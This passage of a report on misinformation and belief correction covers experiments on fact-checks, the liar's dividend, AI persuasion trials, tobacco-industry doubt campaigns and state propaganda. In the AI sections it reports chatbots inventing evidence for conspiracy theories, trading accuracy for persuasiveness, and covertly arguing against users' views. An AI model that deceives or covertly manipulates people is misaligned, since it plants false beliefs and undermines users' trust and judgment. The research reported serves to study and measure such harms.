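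Warnings about falsehoods can lower belief in true news as well. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,305 Americans read an article and then rated the credibility of four true headlines. Participants who had read a false article, or a warning that misinformation was everywhere, gave lower ratings than those who had read about the restoration of a painting. Participants who had read the false article followed by a fact-check did not give lower ratings.

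The researchers used no false headlines, so the result can't show whether discernment fell. The false article's effect also came mainly from the version that denied that humans cause climate change. The headlines that followed contradicted that version, so anyone who believed it would have rated the headlines lower without distrusting the news in general.

A larger project in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong did include false statements. About 6,100 people saw mock Facebook posts with fact-checks, tips for judging news, or coverage of the misinformation problem. In the United States and Poland, most of these posts lowered belief in true statements, and many lowered belief in false ones too. Fact-checks improved Americans' discernment between the two. Discernment got worse among Poles who saw alarming coverage that didn't mention how rare misinformation is. This is the kind of loss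 this report is about, but nobody knows how long it lasted, because only the Americans took a follow-up survey. A week later, all the effects on them had disappeared.

Distrust doesn't always spread to every source. In two experiments that Thorson (2024) describes in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less but print news more. If print news is more reliable than news on social media, the coverage helped these people weigh the two sources better.

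Outside the laboratory, *Misinformation in action* links visits to fake news sites with lower trust in the mainstream media. The researchers surveyed 3,000 Americans before and after the 2018 midterm elections, but only 227 agreed to install software that recorded their browsing, as Rutgers reports in *"Fake News" Lowers Trust in Mainstream Media Across Party Lines, Study Finds*. The link may also arise because people who were already losing faith in the mainstream media went looking for alternatives. In an experiment that got people to read more partisan news, their trust in the media fell, and researchers could still detect the drop nearly a year later. But the extra reading improved their knowledge of recent events, so they had evidently not stopped learning from the news.

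### Calling genuine evidence fake

A politician can take advantage of distrust that other people have created. He can dismiss an accurate report about himself as fake, and researchers call any support he gains by doing so the liar's dividend. Three political scientists looked for it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which a politician had said something offensive. In four of the experiments, they then either saw no response from him or read a statement in which he called the story misinformation. The researchers had written these statements and told participants so at the end.

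When a politician called a written report about him misinformation, support for him rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants opposed him when he said nothing, compared with 32% to 34% when he blamed misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. The same tactic usually had no effect when the report was a video.

In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether the politician had really said the offensive words. Among participants who saw no response from him, 44% believed he had, compared with about 36% of those who read his claim of misinformation. The earlier experiments, which asked less precise questions, had found no clear change in belief. The claim didn't lower trust in the media compared with silence, though no more than a third of participants had trusted the media to begin with. So the tactic seems to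 have misled some people about one event without making them more distrustful in general.

It is also unclear how much the tactic's success depends on public worry about fakes. Calling the story misinformation won more support than an apology, but it did not reliably win more than a plain denial, an option politicians have always had. In another experiment, a fact-check removed the benefit.

Fallis's argument implies that genuine videos are weaker evidence when deepfakes are common. In 2022, politicians still found it hard to dismiss genuine videos, but convincing fakes have become much easier to produce since then. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick studied the effect of a fake by showing about 2,000 people in Britain a video in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump. Viewers were more likely to be unsure whether he had said it than to believe that he had, and the unsure viewers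 had less trust in news on social media. Being unsure about a good fake is sensible, and it isn't a false belief. To test whether the fake had damaged anyone's judgment, researchers would also have to show the same viewers genuine videos and see whether they had become worse at telling genuine videos from fakes.

### Whether fears about misinformation are exaggerated

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not generally gullible, and that they more often reject too much of what they hear than accept too much. The best evidence for his view comes from *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which combined 67 papers in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers had found false. Participants rated the true headlines as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations,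 a large difference. They erred somewhat more by doubting true news than by believing false news. They were more suspicious of headlines that favoured the other political side, but they told true from false about equally well for both sides.

*Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* cites estimates that false information makes up less than 1% of the news people consume. If that is right, excessive suspicion can do more harm than gullibility. Suppose the woman who believes 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones reads 1,000 headlines, ten of which are false. She rejects 297 true headlines and accepts 3 false ones, for a total of 300 mistakes. If she becomes more suspicious and believes only 50% of true headlines and 10% of false ones, she makes 496 mistakes, although her discernment is still 40 points. The same paper describes a simulation by Alberto Acerbi, Sacha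 Altay and Mercier in which small increases in belief in true news likewise helped more than decreases in belief in false news.

So people who think the danger of gullibility is exaggerated have good reason to worry about the cynicism Arendt described. The woman can still tell true headlines from false ones as well as before, but her new suspicion means she learns much less from the honest ones. She might recover quickly if someone showed her how much of the news is true.

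Other findings make the case from Mercier's side less reassuring. Fact-checkers choose which stories to check, and the ones they find false may be unusually easy to spot. Pfänder and Altay mention three papers that instead used fresh headlines collected automatically from news outlets. The 10,170 American participants in those studies showed less discernment than average and believed false news more readily than they doubted true news. Asking people to rate accuracy may also make them think harder about it than they do when scrolling on their phones.

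The figure of less than 1% leaves out misleading stories that contain nothing false. It would exclude most of the stories Victor told Ruth about banks, which were true, and Hayward's imagined campaign, which reports real vaccine injuries but never the number of doses. We can also learn little from a low average about a small group of people who read fabricated news every day.

Finally, sceptics point out that the effects in these experiments are small and tend to fade. Even the direct persuasive effect of false claims is uncertain. Schmid and Bauer (2026) set out to combine randomised trials in *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation* because earlier estimates had been mixed. But most experiments expose people to a few items once, while a television channel can air false claims every evening, before the effect of the last broadcast has worn off. Small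 effects might accumulate this way, but regular viewers might equally get used to the channel's claims and stop reacting to them.

### Whether anyone has measured a lasting loss

No experiment on repetition, corrections or distrust appears to have measured a lasting loss of the ability to recalibrate. Researchers would have to expose one group to falsehoods for a long time, wait some weeks, and then tell both that group and a comparison group whether each of many judgments they made was right. If the exposed group took longer to bring its confidence into line with its accuracy, the falsehoods would have damaged its members' ability to correct themselves.

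Existing results cover only parts of this. Altay and colleagues found overconfidence but didn't show whether feedback would have corrected it. The Polish participants lost some discernment, but it isn't known for how long. The readers of partisan news distrusted the media for almost a year, but a person can distrust a source and still be able to judge its reports.

Researchers would also struggle to justify the full experiment. If it worked, some participants would leave worse at correcting their beliefs, and a debriefing might not undo the damage. Evidence of lasting damage is therefore more likely to come from people who have already spent years exposed to falsehoods, although it is much harder to tell what caused the damage in their case.

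## Experiments with AI systems that argue for falsehoods

Most of the experiments described so far gave people something short to read. A chatbot can argue with one person for ten minutes, answer her objections and make claims faster than she can check them. Since 2025, researchers have used chatbots to run much stronger tests of persuasion, in some of which the chatbot argued for something false. These trials show whether people can correct a belief that a skilled persuader has just given them, and whether they learn to distrust an adviser that keeps misleading them. They don't expose anyone to falsehoods for years.

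### Persuasion by the number of claims

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest trial, in which 76,977 UK adults were each asked to talk with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about one of 707 political issues, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, they moved people about 9 points further towards the model's side than a control group.

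The researchers tried several ways of making the models more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or moral appeals. Models told to focus on facts moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also had a second model pick the most promising of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. This made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

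The most persuasive methods also got the models to make more claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of the claims with a language model that could search the web. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Instructing GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, for instance, lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

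| | Average of all conditions | Most persuasive combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

So the average conversation contained roughly one inaccurate claim and five accurate ones, while the most persuasive kind contained about seven and sixteen.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were a side effect of producing so many claims, rather than what made these conversations persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Instructing one model to make up evidence didn't make it more persuasive either. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, says "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The instruction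 was a weak test, though, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

A plausible reason for the trade-off is that a model soon runs out of well-established facts that support its position and has to turn to doubtful claims. The trade-off isn't inevitable. When the researchers trained models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, the models' claims became more accurate and their persuasiveness hardly changed.

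*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that varied the amount of text directly. It compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models persuaded people more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had paid time to prepare and could win £1,000. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. Length and speed therefore contributed to the model's effect, but most of the effect remained without them.

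These conversations can change what people do as well as what they tell researchers. In the same series of experiments, AI models raised more than three times as much real money for a children's charity as professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses.

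A companion study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, tested whether chatbots could influence voters. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than that of the average political advertisement. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, says that across the *Science* and *Nature* studies, people who had opposed the chatbot's side often moved by 10 points or more.

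The voter chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but in all three countries those that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those on the other side. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in the models' knowledge. Telling a model to be truthful therefore doesn't ensure that it will be equally accurate when arguing for either side.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

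Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether AI can spread false beliefs than political questions, many of which have good arguments on both sides. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. Each participant then discussed the theory with a chatbot that argued for or against it.

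One participant was 49% confident that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft. GPT-4o agreed with the theory and invented evidence for it. By the end of the conversation, the participant was 99% confident.

Costello and colleagues ran four studies. In the first, they used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. In the second, they used the ordinary version, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. In the third, they added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they tested four of the most advanced models at the time and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table gives the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, for all the models except GPT-5.2.

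| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with the truth instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two studies, the rise and the fall in belief differed by amounts that could easily be due to chance, so on average the truth had no advantage when the chatbot was free to lie. Instructing the chatbot to be truthful gave the truth an advantage, partly because GPT-4o then failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations, where GPT-4o often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate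 facts.

In the remaining conversations, GPT-4o still raised belief about two thirds as much as it had without the instruction. It mostly selected and arranged true claims to suggest a false conclusion, much as Victor did with his stories about banks, so fact-checkers would find little to correct.

This result is compatible with the finding that false claims persuade no better than true ones. A model arguing about housing policy can find plenty of true evidence for either side, so it gains little by making up false evidence. True evidence for a false conspiracy theory is scarce, so forbidding lies leaves the model with less to say. Even then, a higher share of lies doesn't make a model more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims less than half as often as Gemini 3 Pro and raised belief more, though the two models differ in many other ways.

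GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. As a result, belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A capable model can therefore largely resist such instructions, but the other three companies' models, released around the same time, did not.

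In the fourth study, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would have publicly shared a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the chatbot argued for the theory, no model raised that share by clearly more than chance. People seem more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe, which might limit how far a planted belief spreads.

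### Correcting what the chatbot planted

Before the session ended, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and had an AI rebut its false claims in a second conversation. In the first study, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant whose confidence in the chemical spraying theory had risen to 99% ended at 10%.

This suggests that a planted belief can be corrected if the deceiver confesses. The chatbot had convinced people of something false, but they still responded to good evidence. But few deceivers confess, and these corrections came within minutes and addressed the particular claims each person had heard. The trial can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had first taught people to distrust anyone who might correct them, as Victor taught Ruth.

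*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* comes closer to testing this. In that trial, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, with instructions to defend the consensus of academic economists and not to make up evidence. It was less persuasive when participants perceived it as politically biased. Telling people that a chatbot is biased could protect them from a partisan one, but here it would have made them less likely to accept an honest correction.

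The fall below the starting point also doesn't prove that the lies had no lasting effect. Rebutting the chatbot's claims is itself an argument against the theory, so belief should end up lower than it began. In the first study, people who heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting point, about twice the drop among those whom the chatbot misled and the researchers then corrected. In the second study, the drops were 12.9 and 3.2 points, respectively. The two groups heard different arguments, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is what one would expect if the lies continued to have some influence, as the retracted report about the warehouse fire did.

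Being misled may also have affected people's trust in AI. In the first study, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after it argued against one. People also rated the misleading chatbot as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. If this is right, a person can end up with both a false belief and more trust in its source. But the difference in trust is small, and a pooled analysis of all four studies in the same paper found a slight difference in the opposite direction.

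Costello and colleagues also report that belief in conspiracy theories the chatbot hadn't discussed rose when it had argued for a conspiracy theory and fell when it had argued against one. They hadn't planned this analysis, and it doesn't show that anyone became worse at telling true claims from false ones.

AI can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories while events are still unfolding. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 Americans within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the murder of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them suspected a conspiracy. A conversation with a chatbot that argued against their theory lowered belief by about 7 points more than a chat about something unrelated, and it also worked better than a list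 of the known facts.

After the assassination attempt on Trump, when people knew almost nothing about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution about what nobody knew yet, asked questions that encouraged people to reflect, and told them to consult credible sources. All of these help a person correct her own beliefs, so they might still help her when she hears about a different event.

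The evidence for such a lasting benefit is mixed. Two months later, when police arrested a second man for trying to kill Trump, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from the public. In the Kirk study, researchers asked about an attack on a church in Michigan a few weeks later and found no such difference, but general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

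### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

A person who can't spot each falsehood could still protect herself by noticing that an adviser is often wrong and relying on it less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser.

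In one experiment, students discussed four questions with an AI adviser that was either right every time or wrong every time. Some learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly, with about 95% confidence on average. This time, every adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to it.

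| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students got feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to distrust the bad adviser when they got feedback. Without feedback, four conversations with an adviser that was always wrong did not detectably reduce their trust, and they followed the bad adviser at least as often as the good one. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers.

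Students were even easier to persuade on questions they were unsure about. In an earlier experiment without feedback, about 90% adopted the adviser's answer, whether the adviser had been right or wrong on the previous four questions. With feedback, 95% followed the good adviser and 61% still followed the bad one.

Feedback protects people well against a source that is always bad, but much less well against one that starts lying after it has earned their trust. Of the students who had seen the adviser prove right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. It was reasonable to trust an adviser with that record, but this time the adviser was wrong. A deceiver could exploit such trust by being honest at first.

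Students without feedback could still partly distinguish true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations of the main experiment, they accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones. But when they rejected an adviser's answer, they didn't seem to count it against the adviser later. Jones and colleagues contrast this with older experiments in which people learned, without any feedback, which human advisers were good. Those advisers gave numerical estimates, and a wild guess about the date of a famous event reveals ignorance. A chatbot can make an equally bad answer sound reasonable by explaining it fluently.

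The simulated user who knew her chatbot might be sycophantic worked out from the conversation alone how far to trust it. Real people didn't manage this, at least over four short conversations, and needed to learn the right answers from somewhere else to recalibrate their trust. The adviser didn't cause this normal limit on human judgment, but the limit makes people very dependent on outside checks. Someone who cuts off those checks can keep people trusting a bad source without discrediting anyone.

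Even students who got feedback couldn't tell why an adviser was wrong. Those whose adviser was always wrong thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have instructions to mislead them. The difference matters because an honest but ignorant adviser may improve with better information, while one with instructions to mislead will use it to mislead more skilfully.

People often ask for advice on questions where they will never get feedback. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied everyday moral dilemmas about whether to act selfishly or generously. In one study, participants used an AI system that had previously given them either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. Its earlier performance had no detectable effect on how much they followed its later recommendations. Absurd reasons may have made a recommendation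 less persuasive, but good reasons made it no more persuasive than giving no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately, without tracking how reliable the system has been.

### Flooding, persuasion or both

The most persuasive chatbots in the *Science* trial overwhelmed people with claims, but unlike in a typical flood, most of the claims were accurate and relevant, and they supported one side. Flooding people with contradictory stories may leave them believing nothing, whereas these chatbots persuaded participants towards a definite opinion.

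The listener still has the same trouble as someone flooded with falsehoods. Suppose she hears 22 claims in ten minutes and would need two minutes to check each one, or 44 minutes in all. If she checks only three at random and 30% are false, there is a 34% chance that all three are accurate. She would then have some reason to trust the rest, including the false ones.

Accurate claims can also mislead because the chatbot selects the ones that support its side. In these trials, the researchers assigned each model a side, and it could usually have produced a long list of claims for the other side too, so the length of the list is poor evidence of which side is right.

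Normally, a convincing argument is more likely to be correct, because true claims are easier to defend. But in the conspiracy trials, GPT-4o was about equally convincing on either side when it was free to lie. A listener who knew only that it had changed her mind by a typical amount would have learned almost nothing about which side was right. With the truth instruction, its arguments against conspiracy theories had more than twice the effect of its arguments for them, so its persuasiveness was again some evidence of which side was right.

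Very large changes of mind were more informative even when the chatbot could lie. In the first study, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Since nearly all the theories were false, a change that large was about 2.3 times as likely when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

Being persuaded by a human may be better evidence that a claim is true than being persuaded by an AI. When Jones and colleagues compared people with GPT-5 as advisers, the human advisers won agreement 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 won agreement 78% and 63% of the time. Agreement with a human adviser therefore favoured the truth by a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with about 1.2 for GPT-5. The difference between the human and AI results could be due to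 chance.

A dense stream of mostly true claims persuades partly by the same means as flooding, because it gives the listener more apparent reasons for a belief than she has time to check. Whether it damages her ability to correct her beliefs depends on what else she can consult. If she closes the chat and looks up the main claims in a good encyclopedia, she has lost only time. But if every source she could consult produced claims in the same way, she would be fully subject to flooding, even though each source was trying to persuade her.

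### Paid volunteers and everyday use

Participants in these trials were volunteers, mostly paid survey takers or students earning course credit. They had agreed to hold a conversation and had little else to do during it. This probably makes the effects larger than they would be elsewhere, although participants in the *Science* trial could have stopped after two exchanges without losing their fee and continued for seven on average. Some may also have reported the change they thought the researchers wanted. Costello and colleagues reply that such a motive wouldn't explain why the chatbot raised people's belief in conspiracy theories without making them more willing to share them.

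Most measurements were taken immediately after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the *Nature* study, about a third of the effect remained. Both studies measured changes in political opinion, but nobody knows how long the false beliefs in the conspiracy trials would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them before participants left.

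*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes a field experiment from November 2026 that tested persuasion when people don't have to pay attention to the persuader's topic. Researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, which changed their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. This had about ten times the effect, 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for secret persuasion and 21 for open persuasion.

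In this case, short experiments overestimated the effect of talking to the same chatbot for weeks, although researchers had worried that they might underestimate it. A likely reason is that people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot they use for other things, so it had few chances to argue. This is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into everyday help, and it suggests that the *Science* and *Nature* results apply mainly to people who agree to discuss the subject. It is less reassuring about someone who returns to a chatbot every evening to talk about one belief, because she brings up the subject herself.

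## Organised campaigns of falsehood and doubt

Researchers who mislead people in a trial must eventually stop and tell them the truth. Companies and governments face no such rule, and some have spread falsehoods and doubt for decades. Their records can show whether anyone sets out to damage other people's ability to correct their beliefs. Internal letters can prove what the organisers wanted, and researchers can often count the messages the organisers sent. The effects of those messages on people are much harder to measure, because that requires a similar group who never received them, and a national campaign leaves very few such people.

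### The tobacco industry

In 1939 the American surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. In 1953 the big cigarette companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Its president, John Hill, thought people would dismiss a plain denial as self-interested. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, he advised the companies to call for more science and to publicise a major controversy, so that the public would think nobody knew for certain whether smoking was harmful. In 1954 Hill and the heads of the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes the committee's strategy as paying for research to amplify the sceptics and create disputes among scientists.

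Tobacco industry figures were even franker in later documents. In January 1964, just after the US Surgeon General had reported on the dangers of smoking, George Weissman of Philip Morris wrote in a memo that the industry must give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking", as quoted in SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking*. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes a 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson that includes the line "Doubt is our product" and describes doubt as the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. In 1972 Fred Panzer, who worked for the industry's Tobacco Institute, described nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". As SourceWatch reports, he added that the industry had also encouraged objective research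 as the only way to settle the question.

The companies wanted people to go on smoking, and nothing in these memos suggests that they also wanted to make people bad at judging evidence in general. But as well as planting the belief that cigarettes are safe, they spread the idea that scientists disagree, which makes that belief harder to correct. A smoker who simply believes cigarettes are safe will change his mind when his doctor shows him a good study, but one who thinks scientists disagree may give the study almost no weight because he assumes that another study found the opposite. Calling for more research is an especially effective way to keep this doubt going, since more research is always possible and careful people ask for it too.

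The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Industry Project List appendix* (2015) describes a Tobacco Institute plan, which company heads approved in 1967, to test whether paid publicity could change what the public knew about the hazards of smoking. The institute would survey opinion before and after. The plan is further evidence of intent. The television networks apparently refused the institute's advertisements in 1970, so at least part of the plan never reached an audience.

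Panzer believed that the strategy had won important battles in the courts, in politics and in public opinion. In his memo, reproduced in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, he also called it only a "holding strategy", but he was trying to persuade his president to adopt a new one. According to *The science of spin*, similar campaigns delayed action on asbestos, opioids, the insecticide DDT and brain injuries in American football. Doubt very plausibly caused delay in the case of tobacco too, but it is hard to say how much, because smokers had other reasons to keep smoking, including addiction.

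The correction was slow. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in 2006 and ordered them to tell the public how they had deceived it. After years of appeals, the advertisements first appeared on prime-time television in November 2017, 63 years after the research committee was founded.

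The campaign may have done wider damage. *The Policy Dystopia Model* argues that it produced doubt about science in general. News organisations reported the supposed controversies uncritically, and some people who couldn't assess the studies concluded that a study can be found to support any position. Someone who thinks this will also discount good research on diet or the climate, so she has lost part of her ability to correct her beliefs on subjects the cigarette companies never mentioned. Confirming that tobacco companies caused this would require separating their influence from everything else that has affected trust in science since the 1950s.

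### When companies argue and when they hide

The tobacco companies had to argue because independent scientists had the evidence, but a company that holds the evidence itself can keep quiet. In *Harming by Deceit*, Meyer and Choo (2023) studied how often companies use each approach. They took the ten largest cases in each of eight types of offence from a database of penalties that US federal agencies had imposed since 2000. These 80 cases accounted for $236 billion, or 35% of all the penalties in the database.

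In 48 of the 80 cases, a company's deception led people to make harmful decisions. Meyer and Choo left out companies that lied only to cover up harm they had already done, as American Electric Power did about its past emissions. In 9 of the 48 cases, the company "sowed doubt" about information that outsiders held. Purdue Pharma, for example, obscured the risks of opioids, which independent studies had shown to be addictive. In the other 39, the company "exploited trust" in information that it controlled. The bank Merrill Lynch told investors that the borrowers behind its mortgage securities were likely to repay, although its own checks had found serious defects in as many as 55% of the loans in one pool.

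Meyer and Choo conclude that a company's control over the evidence shapes its strategy. This is plausible, but their study can't confirm it, because they classified each company's strategy by who controlled the information. They found concealment about four times as common as doubt among these cases, but that may not hold more widely. Paying for friendly research is often legal, so a database of punished offences will tend to miss it. Meyer and Choo also warn that their sample can't show how common either kind of deceit is, and that prosecutors may have exaggerated how much the companies knew.

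Most of the 39 companies seem to have planted false beliefs and done little else. Merrill Lynch's investors, for example, could judge other evidence as well as before. Volkswagen went further by fitting diesel cars with "defeat devices" that lowered emissions during laboratory tests. Regulators had been able to check its claims themselves, but now their tests gave the result Volkswagen wanted. A clean result became almost worthless as evidence, even though the regulators trusted the right instruments and reasoned correctly. The deception eventually failed because people could still measure emissions outside the laboratory.

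All of the companies expected to gain from deceiving people. The evidence from business therefore suggests that companies deliberately damage people's ability to correct their beliefs, but do so in order to sell something. This doesn't excuse them, because damage done for the sake of something else is still deliberate, as when a burglar cuts a telephone line so that nobody can call the police.

### The Russian firehose

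A government may have less need to make people believe anything in particular. In *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, Paul and Matthews (2016), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, described how Russian propaganda had changed since the 2008 war with Georgia. They identified four features: the propagandists send a great many messages through many channels, send them quickly and repetitively, don't care whether the messages are true, and don't care whether they agree with each other.

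Contradictions usually expose a liar, so the last feature makes more sense if the propagandists want to confuse people. In the earlier example of a flood, fabrications that contradicted each other hid the honest reports better than a consistent false story did, at least from a reader who knew about the flood. Repetition could still help a propagandist who wants to be believed, since people in laboratory experiments find repeated statements more credible. Paul and Matthews think Russia has had some success, either by persuading people or by confusing them and drowning out truthful reporting.

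Their evidence for that success is much weaker than their description of the output. They use a short review of persuasion research, including psychology experiments, to explain why the firehose might work. Such experiments can show that a technique can influence somebody, but not that Russian broadcasts left Ukrainians or Georgians less able to tell what was true.

The intent is also uncertain, and counting the messages can't settle it. Five incompatible stories about a plane crash could be part of a plan to exhaust the audience, or they could come from five officials who each said whatever seemed useful that day, which would make the officials bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense.

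### Fabricated posts in China

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released the emails of the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province, China. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary citizens. People call these writers the "50c party" because of a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents per post, but King and colleagues found no sign of such payments. Government agencies had written 99.3% of the posts.

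Nearly all journalists, scholars and social media users thought these writers argued with the government's critics. King and colleagues checked this by sorting three sets of posts by content. They first sorted posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party, then the posts from the leaked emails. Finally, they sorted everything the writers' accounts had published on the social network Weibo, in case the writers had shown their bosses only some of their work.

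| Content | Posts by accused users | Posts in the leaked emails | Posts from the writers' Weibo accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taunting foreign countries | 29% | almost none | almost none |
| Arguing about controversial issues | 36% | almost none | 6% |
| Praise or suggestions without argument | 22% | 14% | 23% |
| Factual reports | 8% | very few | 20% |
| Cheerleading | 5% | about 80% | 51% |

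"Cheerleading" includes patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. The posts came in bursts, often when the government had reason to fear unrest. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in 2013, the Zhanggong office reported one evening that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from events that might lead to protests. The leaked instructions are consistent with this aim but don't state it explicitly. They told the writers to promote unity through positive publicity and to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events". King and colleagues acknowledge that propaganda workers might have written cheerful posts out of habit, but habit doesn't explain the timing as well as distraction does.

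They estimate that the government fabricated 448 million posts in 2013. They reached this figure by assuming that the rest of the country produced roughly as many posts per internet user as Zhanggong did, so it could be well off. Slightly over half of the posts would have appeared on government websites. The other 212 million were spread among about 80 billion posts on commercial sites, which is about one in 380. (King and colleagues give one in 178, but that seems to count the posts on government websites as well.)

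On average, these posts are too few to count as a flood. In simulations by Hahn and colleagues, the delay in finding the truth grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant messages, so one extra message in 380 would make almost no difference. The posts could crowd out other subjects only where many appeared on one site within a few hours. King and colleagues say they couldn't measure how distracting the posts were.

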